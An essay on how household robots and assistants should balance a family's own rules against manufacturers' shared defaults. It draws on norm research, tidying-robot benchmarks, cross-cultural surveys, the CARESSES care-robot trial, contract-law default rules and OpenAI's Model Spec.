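# How home robots and assistants should weigh a household's own rules against general defaults

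## Norms, preferences and defaults in a home

A home robot or household assistant arrives with defaults that its maker chose for all customers. A tidying robot may put bread on the counter, vacuum at any time before ten at night, and enter any room whose door is open. But some families keep bread in the fridge, some take their shoes off at the door, and many have a room or an hour that they want left alone. Designers therefore have to decide when a system should follow a household's own practice instead of a default, how much evidence it needs before switching, and which defaults should hold in every home regardless of what the people there want.

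Psychologists, roboticists and privacy theorists have each studied parts of this problem, often for settings other than the home. In everyday speech, people often use "rule", "norm", "preference" and "default" interchangeably, but a machine that has to act on them must distinguish between them.

### An example household

In a fictional household, two parents, a teenager and a grandmother live with a robot that tidies, fetches and vacuums, and a voice assistant that shares the robot's stored information. Guests come often, some for an hour and some overnight. Four of the family's ways of doing things differ from the robot's default behavior.

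| The family's way | Who keeps to it | What happens when someone does otherwise | What the robot does out of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread in the fridge | All four | Nothing; the loaf stays where it is | Puts bread on the counter |
| Shoes off at the door | All four, and most guests | Whoever is nearest asks the guest to take them off | Ignores what people wear on their feet |
| No robot in the teenager's room | The teenager and one parent; the other parent sends it in for laundry | The teenager protests, nobody else does | Enters any room with an open door |
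| No vacuuming after the grandmother's bedtime, at nine | Everyone | Either parent, or the teenager, puts a stop to it | Vacuums until ten |

### Norms, preferences and habits

*Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (Malle, Bello and Scheutz, 2019) defines a norm as an instruction to do or not do something in a certain context, provided that enough people in the community follow it ("prevalence") and demand that others follow it ("normative demand"). By this definition, a household norm is a rule that members of the home mostly follow and expect each other to follow.

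Punishment is not part of the definition of a norm. Malle and colleagues point out that a community can have a norm it has never needed sanctions to uphold. A robot that recognized a household's rule about shoes only after seeing someone scolded for breaking it might miss the rule for months in a family where everyone complies.

They give milk in coffee as an example of a widespread preference that is not a norm, since many people take it but nobody demands it of anyone else. Standing in line to order the coffee is a norm, because people expect it of each other. A preference is what one person likes or wants, whether or not anyone expects others to respect it. A habit is something a person or a family regularly does without anyone demanding it. Values, such as fairness or dignity, are broader than any of these and can lead to many different instructions in different places.

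Taking shoes off at the door is a household norm because everybody does it and holds guests to it. Keeping bread in the fridge is a habit because, although all four members do it, nobody minds a loaf on the counter. It would become a norm if a parent said that bread goes in the fridge and expected the others to comply.

The robot should probably still put the bread in the fridge, because doing so has no downside and matches what the family does. A household norm gives the robot some reason to remind a guest about shoes, but a mere habit doesn't justify telling a guest where to put the bread. Breaking a norm is also a more serious mistake than misplacing a loaf, which is a small inconvenience, because it gives somebody a fair complaint.

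The vacuuming rule is based on the grandmother's preference for quiet after nine, which she would have even if the others ignored it. The rule is a norm because the others respect that preference and stop each other from vacuuming after nine.

The teenager's room is the hard case. The teenager has at least a preference that the robot stay out. Of the three people who direct the robot (the grandmother never does), two keep it out of the room. The definition leaves open whether two out of three is enough for a norm, and survey data offer no natural cut-off. When Malle and colleagues asked people which norms applied in various everyday scenes, prevalence ranged from 94% for the most common norm to 21% for the eighth most common. Demand is also lopsided, because only the teenager objects when the robot goes in.

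The teenager's rule that the robot stay out of their bedroom seems to be more than a personal preference, though strictly it counts as one that a parent respects. Most people would grant a teenager some say over their own bedroom, and that expectation comes from the wider society and does not depend on how many people in the household share it. A robot that treated the rule as a minor preference would give it too little weight. If both parents kept the robot out and told guests to do the same, the rule would clearly be a household norm.

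### How strong a norm is, and where it holds

Norms come in strengths. English has a ladder of words for them, from "suggested" up to "required" and from "frowned upon" up to "forbidden", and people largely agree on the order of the rungs. Malle, Rosen and colleagues (2020), in *A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots*, put this into a formula:

N := ⟨S, C, A, D_f, P⟩

S is the community, C the context and A the action. D marks whether the norm prescribes, permits or prohibits the action, and its subscript f is the force with which people demand compliance. P is prevalence, the extent to which the community actually obeys the norm. On one version of the scale, force runs from −1 for the strongest prohibitions through 0 for permissions to +1 for the strongest prescriptions.

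For the vacuuming rule, S is the family, C is any time after nine with the grandmother in the house, and A is vacuuming. Its force might be −0.8 and its prevalence near 1. Keeping bread in the fridge would also have a prevalence near 1, but its force would be about 0, which makes it a habit rather than a norm.

The formula fits a family less well than it fits a town. Its single value for force describes how strongly people in general make a demand. Which people make it hardly matters in a community of thousands but matters a great deal in a house of four, where a single figure for the teenager's room would combine one person's strong objection with three people's indifference. A system for homes needs to record who makes the demand as well as how strong it is.

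Norms depend heavily on context too. In an experiment in the 2020 paper, 80 online participants looked at pictures of scenes, such as a library, a boardroom and a bathroom, and typed what one is supposed to do or not allowed to do there. The researchers took the ten most common prescriptions and the ten most common prohibitions for each of eight scenes. Of the 80 prescriptions, 70 appeared in only one scene, compared with 37 of the 80 prohibitions. People seem to tie prescriptions closely to a place and to apply more of their prohibitions across places. The scenes were mostly public, so the exact shares may not hold for kitchens and hallways, but the family's rules also depend on context. For example, a rule about taking shoes off at the front door doesn't apply in the garden. A learned rule's scope is the set of people, rooms, times and situations it applies to.

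A robot does not learn these distinctions just by being trained to please people. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and adjusts its behaviour towards whatever earns reward. Malle and colleagues observe that the reward function of such a system would not, without further work, separate other people's personal preferences from the norms of a community. The system would add thanks for putting the bread away and thanks for keeping quiet at night to the same total. If the difference is to guide the robot, its designers have to represent it somewhere in the system.

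### Shared defaults

A shared default is what the system does in any home until it has reason to do otherwise. The right-hand column of the table lists four. A default may match a norm that most families hold, but it does not have to. Nobody in this family follows the rule "vacuum until ten" or demands that anyone else follow it. The robot uses this rule because it has to do something on its first evening, before it has learned anything about the household.

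The 2020 paper describes a similar idea, a "starting norm base". Researchers first find out which norms a community holds for the robot's role. The robot starts with those norms and proposes actions in a kind of game, and users' feedback refines the norms both before and after the robot goes to work. For a nursing robot, the researchers would also consult training materials and hospital manuals and interview the people involved. A company that sells one robot to many thousands of families has no single community to survey and no manual for any of their homes. Its starting norms have to work tolerably for everyone, so they will suit some families badly.

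A robot or assistant overrides a default when it follows a household norm that differs from that default. A household may replace an adjustable default with its own rule, but no household instruction or habit can change a fixed rule. All four defaults in the table are adjustable.

### Robots and assistants in homes in late 2026

Most robots that families own are still vacuum cleaners. Hart (2026), in *Robot Cleaning Service Gatsby Launches at $150 Per Clean*, cites International Federation of Robotics figures for 2025 showing tens of millions of robot vacuums shipped, compared with roughly 7,000 humanoids in industrial and professional service use. A rule about vacuuming after bedtime is therefore already relevant in many homes.

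Humanoid robots have begun to enter homes as a paid service. Gatsby, a San Francisco company that runs the service but does not build the robots, started selling apartment cleanings for $150 each in May 2026. Its neighbour Tau Robotics opened a pilot to 1,000 households in July at $30 an hour, according to CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*. By November, Tau had completed a couple of hundred cleanings and was charging $60 for a weekly visit by two robots or $100 for a single visit, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review reporter's trial of the service.

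Human operators control Tau's robots remotely, although the company's cofounder Cornelia Weinzierl told the magazine that the robot can already vacuum and mop without help. The operator matters for household rules because a person who sees a row of shoes by the front door can infer that the household takes its shoes off indoors, while a robot working alone has only its training, its sensors and any information it has stored about the house.

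Robots for sale also rely on remote help. 1X is taking orders for its NEO humanoid at $20,000, or $499 a month, with the first US deliveries due in 2026. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that NEO will arrive with basic autonomy and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder jobs.

Some household assistants now keep a long-term memory. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, a report from the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, describes a robot dog from China Mobile with a memory module. When its owner comes home, the dog switches on the air conditioning and the air purifier according to the weather and the owner's habits. The owner can also ask for things "the way I usually have it", and a large language model turns the request into instructions for the rice cooker. The dog acts on one owner's habits, so it would be unclear whose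 habits it should follow in a household of four.

In September 2026 Figure, a Californian robot maker, published a test of humanoids working alone in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area, using its Helix 2.5 model. The robots had practised the three tasks elsewhere, but the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to them. They succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), according to 爱范儿's *机器人首次“空手闯进”30个陌生家庭，进门就干活* (2026). Hart reports that they did best at making beds (67%) and worst at tidying toys (40%). A version without pretraining on Figure's large dataset of human behaviour succeeded in 9% of trials.

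Figure's scoring method matters more here than the percentages. According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, the robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, fold each towel completely and place it in a basket, or pull the pillows and the corners of the cover into the top third of the bed and leave it smooth. A single safety intervention by a human counted as failure. The standard was the same in all 30 homes and did not account for where a particular family likes its towels. The 56% therefore measures how well a robot carries out a shared default in an unfamiliar room. Household rules are an additional requirement, and they will matter more as the rate climbs, because a robot must be able to make a bed before it can make it the way a family prefers.

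Training alone is unlikely to supply those rules. Liu Shaoshan, who heads an embodied-intelligence centre at a Shenzhen research institute, told the Wuzhen reporters that nobody can train a separate system for every household. One general model has to serve them all, and it has to get each family's rules some other way.

A household's rules usually reach a robot through its planner and memory. The planner can be a language model, or a vision-language model that takes in camera images as well as text. It turns a request and a view of the room into a series of steps, which a faster controller converts into movement. In Figure's *Helix*, an earlier version of the company's system, the controller issues actions 200 times a second. Memory is the information about a household or user that the system stores and uses in later decisions. It often consists of short notes that software adds to the planner's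 input, so a line such as "bread goes in the fridge" can change the plan without retraining.

### Over-personalizing and under-personalizing

A system with both defaults and a memory can go wrong in two ways. One is under-personalizing, which means following the shared default when the household's own rule should apply. For example, the parents have told the robot that the grandmother goes to bed at nine, but it vacuums the hallway outside her door at half past nine because its default allows vacuuming until ten.

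A robot over-personalizes when it acts on something it has learned about a household or person where the shared default would have been right. For example, suppose a robot has learned not to vacuum after the grandmother's bedtime. If she is away for the week and the teenager drops a bag of rice on the kitchen floor at half past nine, the robot over-personalizes by declining to vacuum. A robot that is slower to leave its defaults will make this mistake less often, but it will wake the grandmother more often when she is home.

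## Where shared defaults come from and whom they fit

A manufacturer can set a household robot's defaults in four ways. It can ask many people what they do and adopt the most common answer, follow the norms of the customer's culture, choose the defaults itself, or rely on whatever a trained model learned from text and images. Each method fits some homes poorly, and which homes those are can vary by method.

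### The average of many people's answers

*Housekeep* (Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2022) tests whether a simulated robot can find misplaced objects in an unfamiliar house and put them away without being told what belongs where. To score the robot's "common sense", the researchers built an answer key from a survey of 372 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks.

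Each participant saw an object, such as a salt shaker, and a room, such as a kitchen. They sorted the room's shelves, counters and other surfaces into places where the object would be after tidying, places where it might be before tidying, and places where it was unlikely to be. They also ranked the places in the first two groups. Ten people judged each pairing of 268 kinds of object with 17 kinds of room, and the work took 1,633 hours in all.

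A place counted as correct if more than half of the raters put it in the "after tidying" group. An object could have several correct places, but a place that only four in ten raters chose did not count. One of the test's secondary scores, though, gives credit in proportion to how many raters agreed.

The raters did not agree especially well. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. About 90% of the data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which by convention means roughly 0.2 to 0.6. This overstates the raters' agreement, because the researchers kept only the eight most consistent of every ten answers before calculating it. Raters agreed most about sports equipment, tools and stationery, and least about fruit, medicines and packaged food, which some people keep in a cupboard and others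 on the counter or in the fridge.

Kant and colleagues regard the result as a high-quality record of preferences that most raters share. That is fair for an answer key, but a majority answer can be a poor guide to one kitchen. Suppose that for each of 20 kitchen items, 70% of households keep it in the usual place. The average household then keeps six of the 20 somewhere else. Defaults built from majority answers will fit nearly every household badly in some respect.

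The survey also recorded where people would put things, but not whether they would mind if someone put them elsewhere. In the terms Malle and colleagues use, it measured something like prevalence but not demand. From these answers, a robot could not tell that misplacing a box of medicine that a parent insists on keeping out of reach matters more than misplacing a loaf of bread.

### Developers' decisions and trained models

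A developer can set a default such as "vacuum until ten" without a survey, by picking an hour that seems reasonable. Such a default fits poorly for people whose lives the developer did not picture, such as a nurse who works nights and sleeps until mid-afternoon. Developers' decisions also shape defaults that look like survey results. In Housekeep, for example, the researchers chose the website, the 50% threshold and the wording of the three groups.

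A trained model can pass on a developer's decision without anyone noticing. In *TIDEE*, Sarch, Fang and colleagues (2022) built a simulated tidying robot that learned where things belong from 20 virtual houses. During training, the correct place for each object was the surface it sat on in the simulator's original scenes. The robot therefore got its "common sense" from whoever furnished those rooms, and it will suit people whose homes look similar.

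Users can correct TIDEE. If a user says "I want my alarm clock on the bed stand", the software writes a sentence describing the clock there and labels it correct. It labels as incorrect any sentences that put the clock elsewhere, such as on the desk. It then uses the labelled sentences to retrain the part that spots misplaced objects.

Large language models learn from far more material than 20 houses, and nobody chose most of the defaults they end up with, so developers have to test a model to find out what its defaults are. *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024) reports experiments in which such models showed a consistent pattern of discrimination between nationalities of the Global North and the Global South. It also describes a "paradox of inclusion", in which mentioning a minority or very specific trait can trigger offensive behaviour that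 a more common description would not.

The paradox matters for household assistants because the obvious way to fix a bad default is to tell the system more about the household. A family poorly served by a learned default might get worse treatment after describing itself. The family would probably do better to state the rule it wants, such as "shoes off at the door", than to give its religion or nationality and let the model guess the rule.

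### How much people's answers differ between countries

A company might set a separate default for each country if one average cannot suit everybody. Li, Milani and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptions of Domestic Robots' Normative Behavior Across Cultures*, collected the kind of data the company would need. They surveyed people in the United States and China online about what a domestic robot should do, and kept 301 American and 435 Chinese responses after removing incomplete and careless ones.

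Every respondent read 15 scenarios in which norms conflicted. The norms came from a list of ten: safety, consideration, privacy, security, efficiency, compliance with social rules, following the owner's commands, accommodating people's behaviour, honesty and loyalty. Each scenario offered two or three actions, and respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers also varied the details at random, so one person read about a fire and another about a burst pipe.

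They published results for six scenarios. In one, an emergency happens while the owner is in the bathroom. In another, the robot is keeping to the right in a hallway when a person comes towards it on the same side. In a third, the robot overhears at dinner that a guest may be allergic to the dish.

| Scenario and action | US mean | China mean | Variation that country accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
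| Bathroom: barge in | 5.35 | 4.56 | 3.9% |
| Bathroom: knock first | 4.32 | 4.79 | 1.5% |
| Outfit: judge it honestly | 5.40 | 4.69 | 4.8% |
| Outfit: be tactful | 3.94 | 5.14 | 10.0% |
| Hallway: stay on the right | 2.65 | 3.34 | 4.1% |
| Hallway: move over to accommodate the person | 5.61 | 4.64 | 8.8% |
| Allergy: interrupt and tell everyone | 4.49 | 3.56 | 5.7% |
| Allergy: take no action | 1.66 | 4.21 | 39.0% |

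All of these differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would very rarely produce gaps this large in samples of this size. But people's ratings can overlap a great deal between countries even when the averages clearly differ. The last column gives the share of the variation in ratings that is associated with the respondent's country. For the bathroom, the outfit and the hallway, that share is 1.5% to 10%, so at least 90% of the variation is not associated with country.

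In the bathroom scenario, a rough calculation from the published means and spreads suggests that a randomly chosen American respondent would be keener on barging in than a randomly chosen Chinese respondent about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no national difference. The Chinese respondents as a group preferred knocking to barging in by only 0.23 points, while individual ratings typically lay almost two points from the average. A company whose robots barged in by default in America and knocked first in China would be following the data but would still misjudge many homes in both countries.

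The type of emergency mattered more than the respondents' country. People were more willing to have the robot barge in during a fire than after a pipe burst, and the type of emergency accounted for 10.3% of the variation in their ratings of barging in. When the robot was judging an outfit, Chinese respondents wanted much more honesty if the wearer was a stranger (5.61) than if it was the robot's owner (4.16), while Americans made no significant distinction. Li and colleagues conclude that robots need to reason about context, and they warn against simply programming in the norms that designers think appropriate. But they also recommend that robots for Chinese users give social conventions more weight in cases like the bathroom and the hallway.

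The allergy scenario is the exception. Both groups thought it best for the robot to tell only the owner, but they disagreed sharply about the robot doing nothing, and country accounted for 39% of the variation. Li and colleagues suggest that they disagreed because food allergies are less common in Asia and people there take them less seriously. Nationality can therefore help predict how people will answer a particular question, but a designer would have to ask people that question to find out whether it does.

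Even the small percentages may overstate the role of culture, because some of the apparent national difference could be due to age or sex. The American respondents were on average ten years older than the Chinese ones (40.6 against 30.9), and women made up about half of the American sample but nearly two-thirds of the Chinese one. The wider literature doesn't settle the question either. *Social Robots on a Global Stage* (Lim, Rooksby and Cross, 2020) reviewed 50 studies of culture and robots and found that inconsistent methods and small samples made it hard to generalise.

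### CARESSES and culture as a first guess

CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project that started in 2017, aimed to create a care robot for older people that adapts to their customs without assuming too much from their culture. *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017) proposes treating a person's national culture as a "hint" about their cultural identity. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (2018) adds that the robot should take account of how a group's shared characteristics vary from one individual to another.

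*Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue Flow Management for Social Robots and Conversational Agents* (Grassi, Recchiuto and Sgorbissa, 2021) describes a system that stores its knowledge in three layers. The general layer lists concepts from every culture the system covers, such as tea and coffee. The cultural layer holds the probability that a member of a given group will like each concept, so the robot starts by guessing that an English person would rather talk about tea and an Italian about coffee. The personal layer records what a particular user has said. In the paper's example, a fictional Mrs Dorothy Smith turns out to be even fonder of tea than the average English person, and from then on the robot uses her own value instead of the group's.

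The probabilities in the cultural layer were starting guesses too. The team set them with help from experts in transcultural nursing, which studies how culture affects care, and by looking up habits on the internet. Developers of such a system therefore partly decide what counts as the "norms of a culture".

In *Knowledge Representation for Culturally Competent Personal Robots* (2019), Bruno, Recchiuto and colleagues tested whether the cultural layer helps a robot learn about a person faster. They asked 124 Italians and 35 Germans 122 questions about their habits and attitudes, then replayed the answers to different versions of the software. Each version chose which question to ask next, and the researchers counted how many questions it needed to find everything the person had said yes to. One version asked in random order, while another started with the habits most likely for the person's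 nationality and revised its estimates after every answer.

The best cultural version found half of a person's "yes" answers with fewer than half of the questions that random order required. The software beat random order even when the researchers entered an Italian's or a German's nationality as Japanese. That is reassuring about wrong guesses, but random order is easy to beat. A more useful comparison is with a version that had the same cultural knowledge but not the user's nationality. Knowing the nationality helped with the Italians but made less difference with the Germans, possibly because many of them had lived in Italy for a long time.

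The project finished with a trial in nine care homes, eight in England and one in Japan. *The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) reports on the 33 residents who completed the trial. Fifteen identified as English, 15 as Indian and three as Japanese. Twelve residents had a Pepper humanoid robot with the full cultural system, eleven had a Pepper with a more limited one, and ten received their usual care. Residents with a robot could use it for up to 18 hours over two weeks.

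The full system had information about the resident's culture from the start. With an English resident, it might wave and bring up football, while the limited system might bow and ask about sumo wrestling. Both adapted to the individual in the second week, but only the full system used an answer on one topic to revise its assumptions about related ones.

Average emotional wellbeing, scored from 0 to 100 on a questionnaire, rose from 83.0 to 89.3 among residents with the full system and barely changed among those with the limited one (74.2 to 74.9). It fell from 82.8 to 67.6 among residents who received usual care and no robot. The difference between the full system and usual care was statistically significant (p = 0.019), but most of it came from the fall in the usual-care group, where some residents may have been disappointed not to get a robot.

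The comparison between the two robots matters most for the question of defaults, and the trial found no significant difference between them. Two measures came close, overall mental health and how far emotional problems limited everyday activities, with p-values between 0.05 and 0.07 against a threshold of 0.05. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Residents also rated how culturally competent their robot seemed, and after two weeks the full system scored 22.4 out of 28 and the limited one 21.3. Both scores had risen by more than that gap since the end of the first week, perhaps because the robots had begun adapting to the individual or because the residents had got used to them.

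Each robot in the trial served one resident in a private room. A family home would need another layer between the culture and the person for the rules its members share.

### The stereotyping objection

Critics object that a cultural default is a stereotype built into a machine. *Anthropology in the Clinic* makes the same argument about medicine, where training in "cultural competency" can turn into a list of dos and don'ts for patients of each ethnicity. It adds that culture is not always central to a case, and that looking for a cultural explanation can get in the way of finding a practical one. Similarly, a robot might assume a family eats late because they are Spanish when the reason is that one parent works until nine. It would then wrongly expect late dinners to continue after the parent changed jobs.

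Mansouri and Taylor (2023), in *Does Cultural Robotics Need Culture?*, point out that most robotics research equates culture with nationality. That leaves out immigrants, refugees, religious minorities and anyone else who doesn't live the way people of their nationality are expected to. Ornelas, Smith and Mansouri (2021), in *Culture Is Not What You Think It Is*, add stateless people, who have no nationality, and note that cultures change. Evidence about national habits is also often thin, because many studies recruit university students and treat them as representative of a whole country.

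The CARESSES researchers accept much of this. Bruno and colleagues say that a robot with only cultural knowledge would stereotype people, for example by assuming that all British women have tea at five. But they argue that a robot with no cultural knowledge would either put its owner through a long and tedious set-up or work with reduced functions for an unpredictable time while it learns. They would rather have it make an "educated guess" and ask the person to confirm it. The guess can combine nationalities, so for an Italian woman from German-speaking Alto Adige, the software could start at 70% Italian and 30% German.

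The reply is persuasive when the robot asks before acting and a wrong guess does little harm. An English coffee drinker who is asked about tea can simply say no. The reply is weaker when the robot acts first. In one of the project's scripts, Pepper sees that a woman is wearing a sari, infers that she is Indian and greets her with a namaste. If she was born in Leeds and resented the assumption, a later correction would not undo the offence. Asking people which culture they identify with, as the later CARESSES system does, avoids that particular mistake.

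The reply also depends on somebody correcting the robot. A guest visiting for an hour may not bother, and a grandmother who never gives the robot orders may put up with a wrong guess for months. The robot would then keep treating its first guess as if the household had agreed to it.

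## Which defaults a household may change

The hour when a robot stops vacuuming is an adjustable default. A family can change it to nine, and nobody outside the home has reason to object. But the family shouldn't be able to make the robot keep pushing when its arm meets a person, so stopping on contact is a fixed rule.

A fixed rule can have conditions. For example, a maker might forbid its robot to lift people unless a trained carer is in the room. The robot will then lift someone on some days and not on others, but the rule is still fixed because the family can't change the condition.

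### Default and mandatory rules in contract law

Contract lawyers divide rules in much the same way. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner (1989) distinguished default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise, from "immutable" (also called mandatory) rules, which apply whatever the contract says. In American sales law, a buyer and seller can agree to drop a merchant's implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose, but not the duty to act in good faith.

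Ayres and Gertner gave two grounds for making a rule immutable. It can protect someone inside the contract from agreeing to something bad for them, or it can protect outsiders whom the contract affects. In a home, a grandmother may go along with a house rule that hurts her because she depends on the people who made it, and a guest may suffer from a rule she has never heard of. If a house rule threatens nobody in either position, a robot's maker has little ground for preventing the family from setting it.

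They also challenged the idea that a default should always match what most people would choose. A "penalty default" is one that the parties probably don't want, which gives them a reason to state what they do want. If an American sales contract leaves out the price, a court will fill in a reasonable one, but if the contract leaves out the quantity, the court generally won't enforce it. A home robot could likewise start by not opening the front door to anyone. Few families would want that permanently, but it prompts them to say who may come in and keeps strangers out until they decide. A penalty default would only be a nuisance for a choice like which bread to buy.

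In *Regulating Opt-Out* (2012), Ayres later called the rules for replacing a default "altering rules". Changing one contract term may require a signature, while a handshake is enough for another. A robot needs altering rules too. Seeing bread in the fridge every day might be enough for it to start putting the loaf there, but a family that often leaves the front door ajar hasn't given the robot permission to let people in.

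The analogy to contracts is limited because a contract mainly binds the people who agreed to it, while a household's rules also govern children, relatives who moved in later and visitors. The case for fixed rules is therefore stronger in a home than in a deal between two companies.

### Defaults tailored to the person

A maker could also try to give each household better defaults from the start, as the CARESSES team did with culture. Legal scholars have argued over personalized defaults too. Cass Sunstein, in *Deciding by Default* (2013), pointed out that people tend to keep a default, out of inertia or because they take it as advice, so one that fits badly can stay in place for years. A personalized default can fit well without making anyone answer a list of questions.

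In *Personalizing Default Rules and Disclosure with Big Data* (2014), Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed a way to produce such defaults. A sample of people, whom they call "guinea pigs", would get plenty of information and time to choose their terms. Their choices would become the defaults for other people with similar traits and behaviour. A robot maker could do this with a few hundred volunteer families and start each new customer on the settings that similar families chose.

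These scholars also saw drawbacks to tailoring defaults, including the need for personal data. Sunstein noted that people who never have to choose may not learn what they want, and that defaults based on past choices can hold people to old tastes. Porat and Strahilevitz considered stereotyping and strategic behaviour, in which people act differently to get better terms. Strategic behaviour is a small worry at home, since nobody gains by misleading a robot about their choice of bread, but privacy is a larger one. The maker could guess that vacuuming should stop at nine only by knowing that an older person lives there and when she goes to bed, whereas the family could just tell the robot the hour.

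Tailored defaults are probably most useful for things people won't bother to specify, such as which shelf the glasses go on. Even then, a tailored default is the maker's guess, so the household's own rule should override it as easily as it would any other default.

### The argument for household authority

The case for letting households overrule a maker's defaults has three premises.

1. The home is its members' own sphere, so outsiders need a strong reason to decide how they live there.
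2. The members bear the consequences of their rules.
3. The members know their circumstances better than a manufacturer does.

If all three hold, a robot in the home should follow the members' rules where they differ from the maker's defaults.

The premise that members know best could weaken as robots improve, because it depends on who is more likely to be right. A robot with a year of records on the grandmother's stumbles might estimate her risk of falling more accurately than her family does. The premise that the home is the members' own sphere would still stand, because people are entitled to run their home in ways that a better-informed outsider would advise against. The European Convention on Human Rights, for instance, protects private and family life and the home whether or not the family lives sensibly.

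A robot should follow a household's odd but harmless rules without asking for a reason. Suppose nobody in the family may leave a loaf upside down, because the grandmother believes it brings bad luck. All three premises hold, and obeying takes the robot only a moment's care. A robot that followed only the rules it could justify would impose the tastes of the majority, or of its maker, on everyone else.

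**A rule that endangers a child.** A couple with a two-year-old find their stair gate a nuisance and tell the robot to leave it open. They know the child and may have watched her manage the stairs for months. But she is the one who would fall, and she is too young to accept the risk. The robot can't disregard the rule for that reason alone, because parents make most decisions for a two-year-old, and a robot shouldn't contest her bedtime. It has to consider how likely and how serious the harm is. The robot could leave the gate open while a parent is close by, and call out and shut it if the child heads for the stairs alone. If the parents told it to store dishwasher tablets in a cupboard she can reach, it should refuse, since the robot itself would be creating the danger and a higher shelf would be almost as convenient.

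**A rule that harms a guest.** A family doesn't want its robot to speak at dinner, but a guest who has told the robot about her nut allergy starts eating a dish that it knows contains peanuts. The robot should warn her, because she would suffer the consequences, the family may not know about the allergy, and their right to set rules at their own table doesn't extend to risking her life. A guest accepts many of a household's rules by coming in, but only those she knows about. A rule that she take off her shoes at the door is different because she can see what it involves, it is only a small inconvenience, and she can leave if she objects.

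Makers can't assume that everyone agrees even about a guest's possible allergy, since Li and colleagues' American and Chinese respondents differed over it. Both groups preferred that the robot speak quietly to the owner, but that may be too late if the guest is about to eat.

**A rule that confines an adult.** The grandmother once got lost on an evening walk, and the parents tell the robot to block the door if she tries to go out after dark. It is her home too, so the premise about the members' own sphere supports her as much as them, and she is the one who would be confined. The parents may know something important, such as an early diagnosis of dementia, but the robot can't judge whether she can decide for herself, and relatives generally have no power to lock in an adult who can. The robot should let her pass, mention that it is dark, and offer to ring someone who could walk with her.

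The case gets harder if she asked for the rule herself last spring, when she was thinking clearly. Psychiatrists and ethicists call this a Ulysses contract, and they disagree about when the earlier wish should override the later one. A robot is a poor judge of that, so it would do better to fetch a person than to choose between her two instructions.

### A working order of priority

Household authority is strongest when the people who make a rule are the people who live with its effects, and the hard cases show what should outrank it when they are not. They suggest this order, from strongest to weakest:

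1. Serious harm and the law
2. The claims of people who have not consented to the household's rules
3. Household norms
4. Individual preferences
5. Shared defaults

When two considerations conflict, the robot follows the higher-ranked one. It interrupts a silent dinner if someone has a severe allergic reaction, because the emergency outranks the norm about silence. It stops vacuuming at nine because a household norm outranks a default. A habit, such as keeping bread in the fridge, ranks with the preferences.

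Applied strictly, the order gives some bad answers, for example about risks that people take for themselves. Suppose the grandmother keeps a loose rug by her bed because her late husband bought it. She could trip on it and break a hip, and because avoiding serious harm ranks first, the robot would have to take the rug away. Most adults would find that insulting. The top rank should cover serious harm to others and to people who can't understand the risk, but not a risk that an informed adult accepts for herself.

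Putting the law at the top creates a different problem, because the robot would have to follow even petty laws. If a town fined people for throwing glass in the general waste, the robot would have to refuse to bin a jam jar. Other laws threaten the people in the home. Designers could limit the top rank to laws against serious offences. They could also treat refusing to help someone break the law separately from reporting them for it.

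If every wish of a person who hasn't consented outranked the household's norms, any visitor could keep his shoes on and choose what everyone watches on television. Such a person's claims should outrank those norms only if they carry some weight, as claims about health or privacy do.

The order works worst for decisions about the grandmother's own body. Suppose the family's norm is that the robot helps her out of the bath, but she would rather it didn't touch her. The order puts the norm above her preference, which is plainly wrong. Treating her as a person who has not consented would fix this case, but then a teenager who dislikes chores could claim the same status. It would be better to make a narrower exception that puts a person's say over their own body, and to a lesser degree their own room, above the household's norms. Most other disputes between members need a procedure for settling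 them, which no simple ranking provides.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic let users change

Developers of general-purpose assistants have had to write down similar priorities. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. The household examples in this table are illustrations and do not come from OpenAI.

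| Level | Who or what can override a rule at this level | How a home robot might use it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Don't help anyone injure a person |
| System | OpenAI only | Take extra care with users under 18 |
| Developer | The company that builds the product | Stay off the balcony |
| User | An explicit instruction from the user or developer | Speak politely to everyone |
| Guideline | An instruction, or just a hint from context or past behaviour | Put bread on the counter |

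A household cannot change the rules at the top two levels, but it can adjust the defaults at the user and guideline levels. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list no change to the levels in later updates to the document, the most recent of which was in August 2026. The December 2025 update added principles for users aged 13 to 17, which OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) justifies by teenagers' different developmental needs. A fixed rule can therefore depend on who is using the system.

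The difference between the user and guideline levels is an altering rule in Ayres's sense, meaning a rule about how a default can be changed. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that tone and style may adapt to hints, but that defaults such as truthfulness should change only when someone explicitly asks, so that they don't drift unnoticed. Home robots need this distinction at least as much as chatbots do. A robot that learned manners by observation might start talking over the grandmother after watching her family do it for a month.

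In one pair of OpenAI's examples, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn. The model should write the ad if the user asks for "no parents", but if the user asks for "no white people" it should offer a version without the exclusion, because the ban on discriminating against protected groups is at root level. People may choose whom they live with by way of life, but they can't have the assistant help them exclude a race. This fits an order of priority that puts outsiders' weightier claims above the household's own rules.

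The document fits a shared home less well in other respects. A guest has no level of authority of her own, although OpenAI wants its models to consider third parties when they interpret instructions, and to favour actions that disturb users and non-users as little as possible. Two parents would presumably both count as "the user", and since a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, the model would follow whichever parent spoke last if they disagreed.

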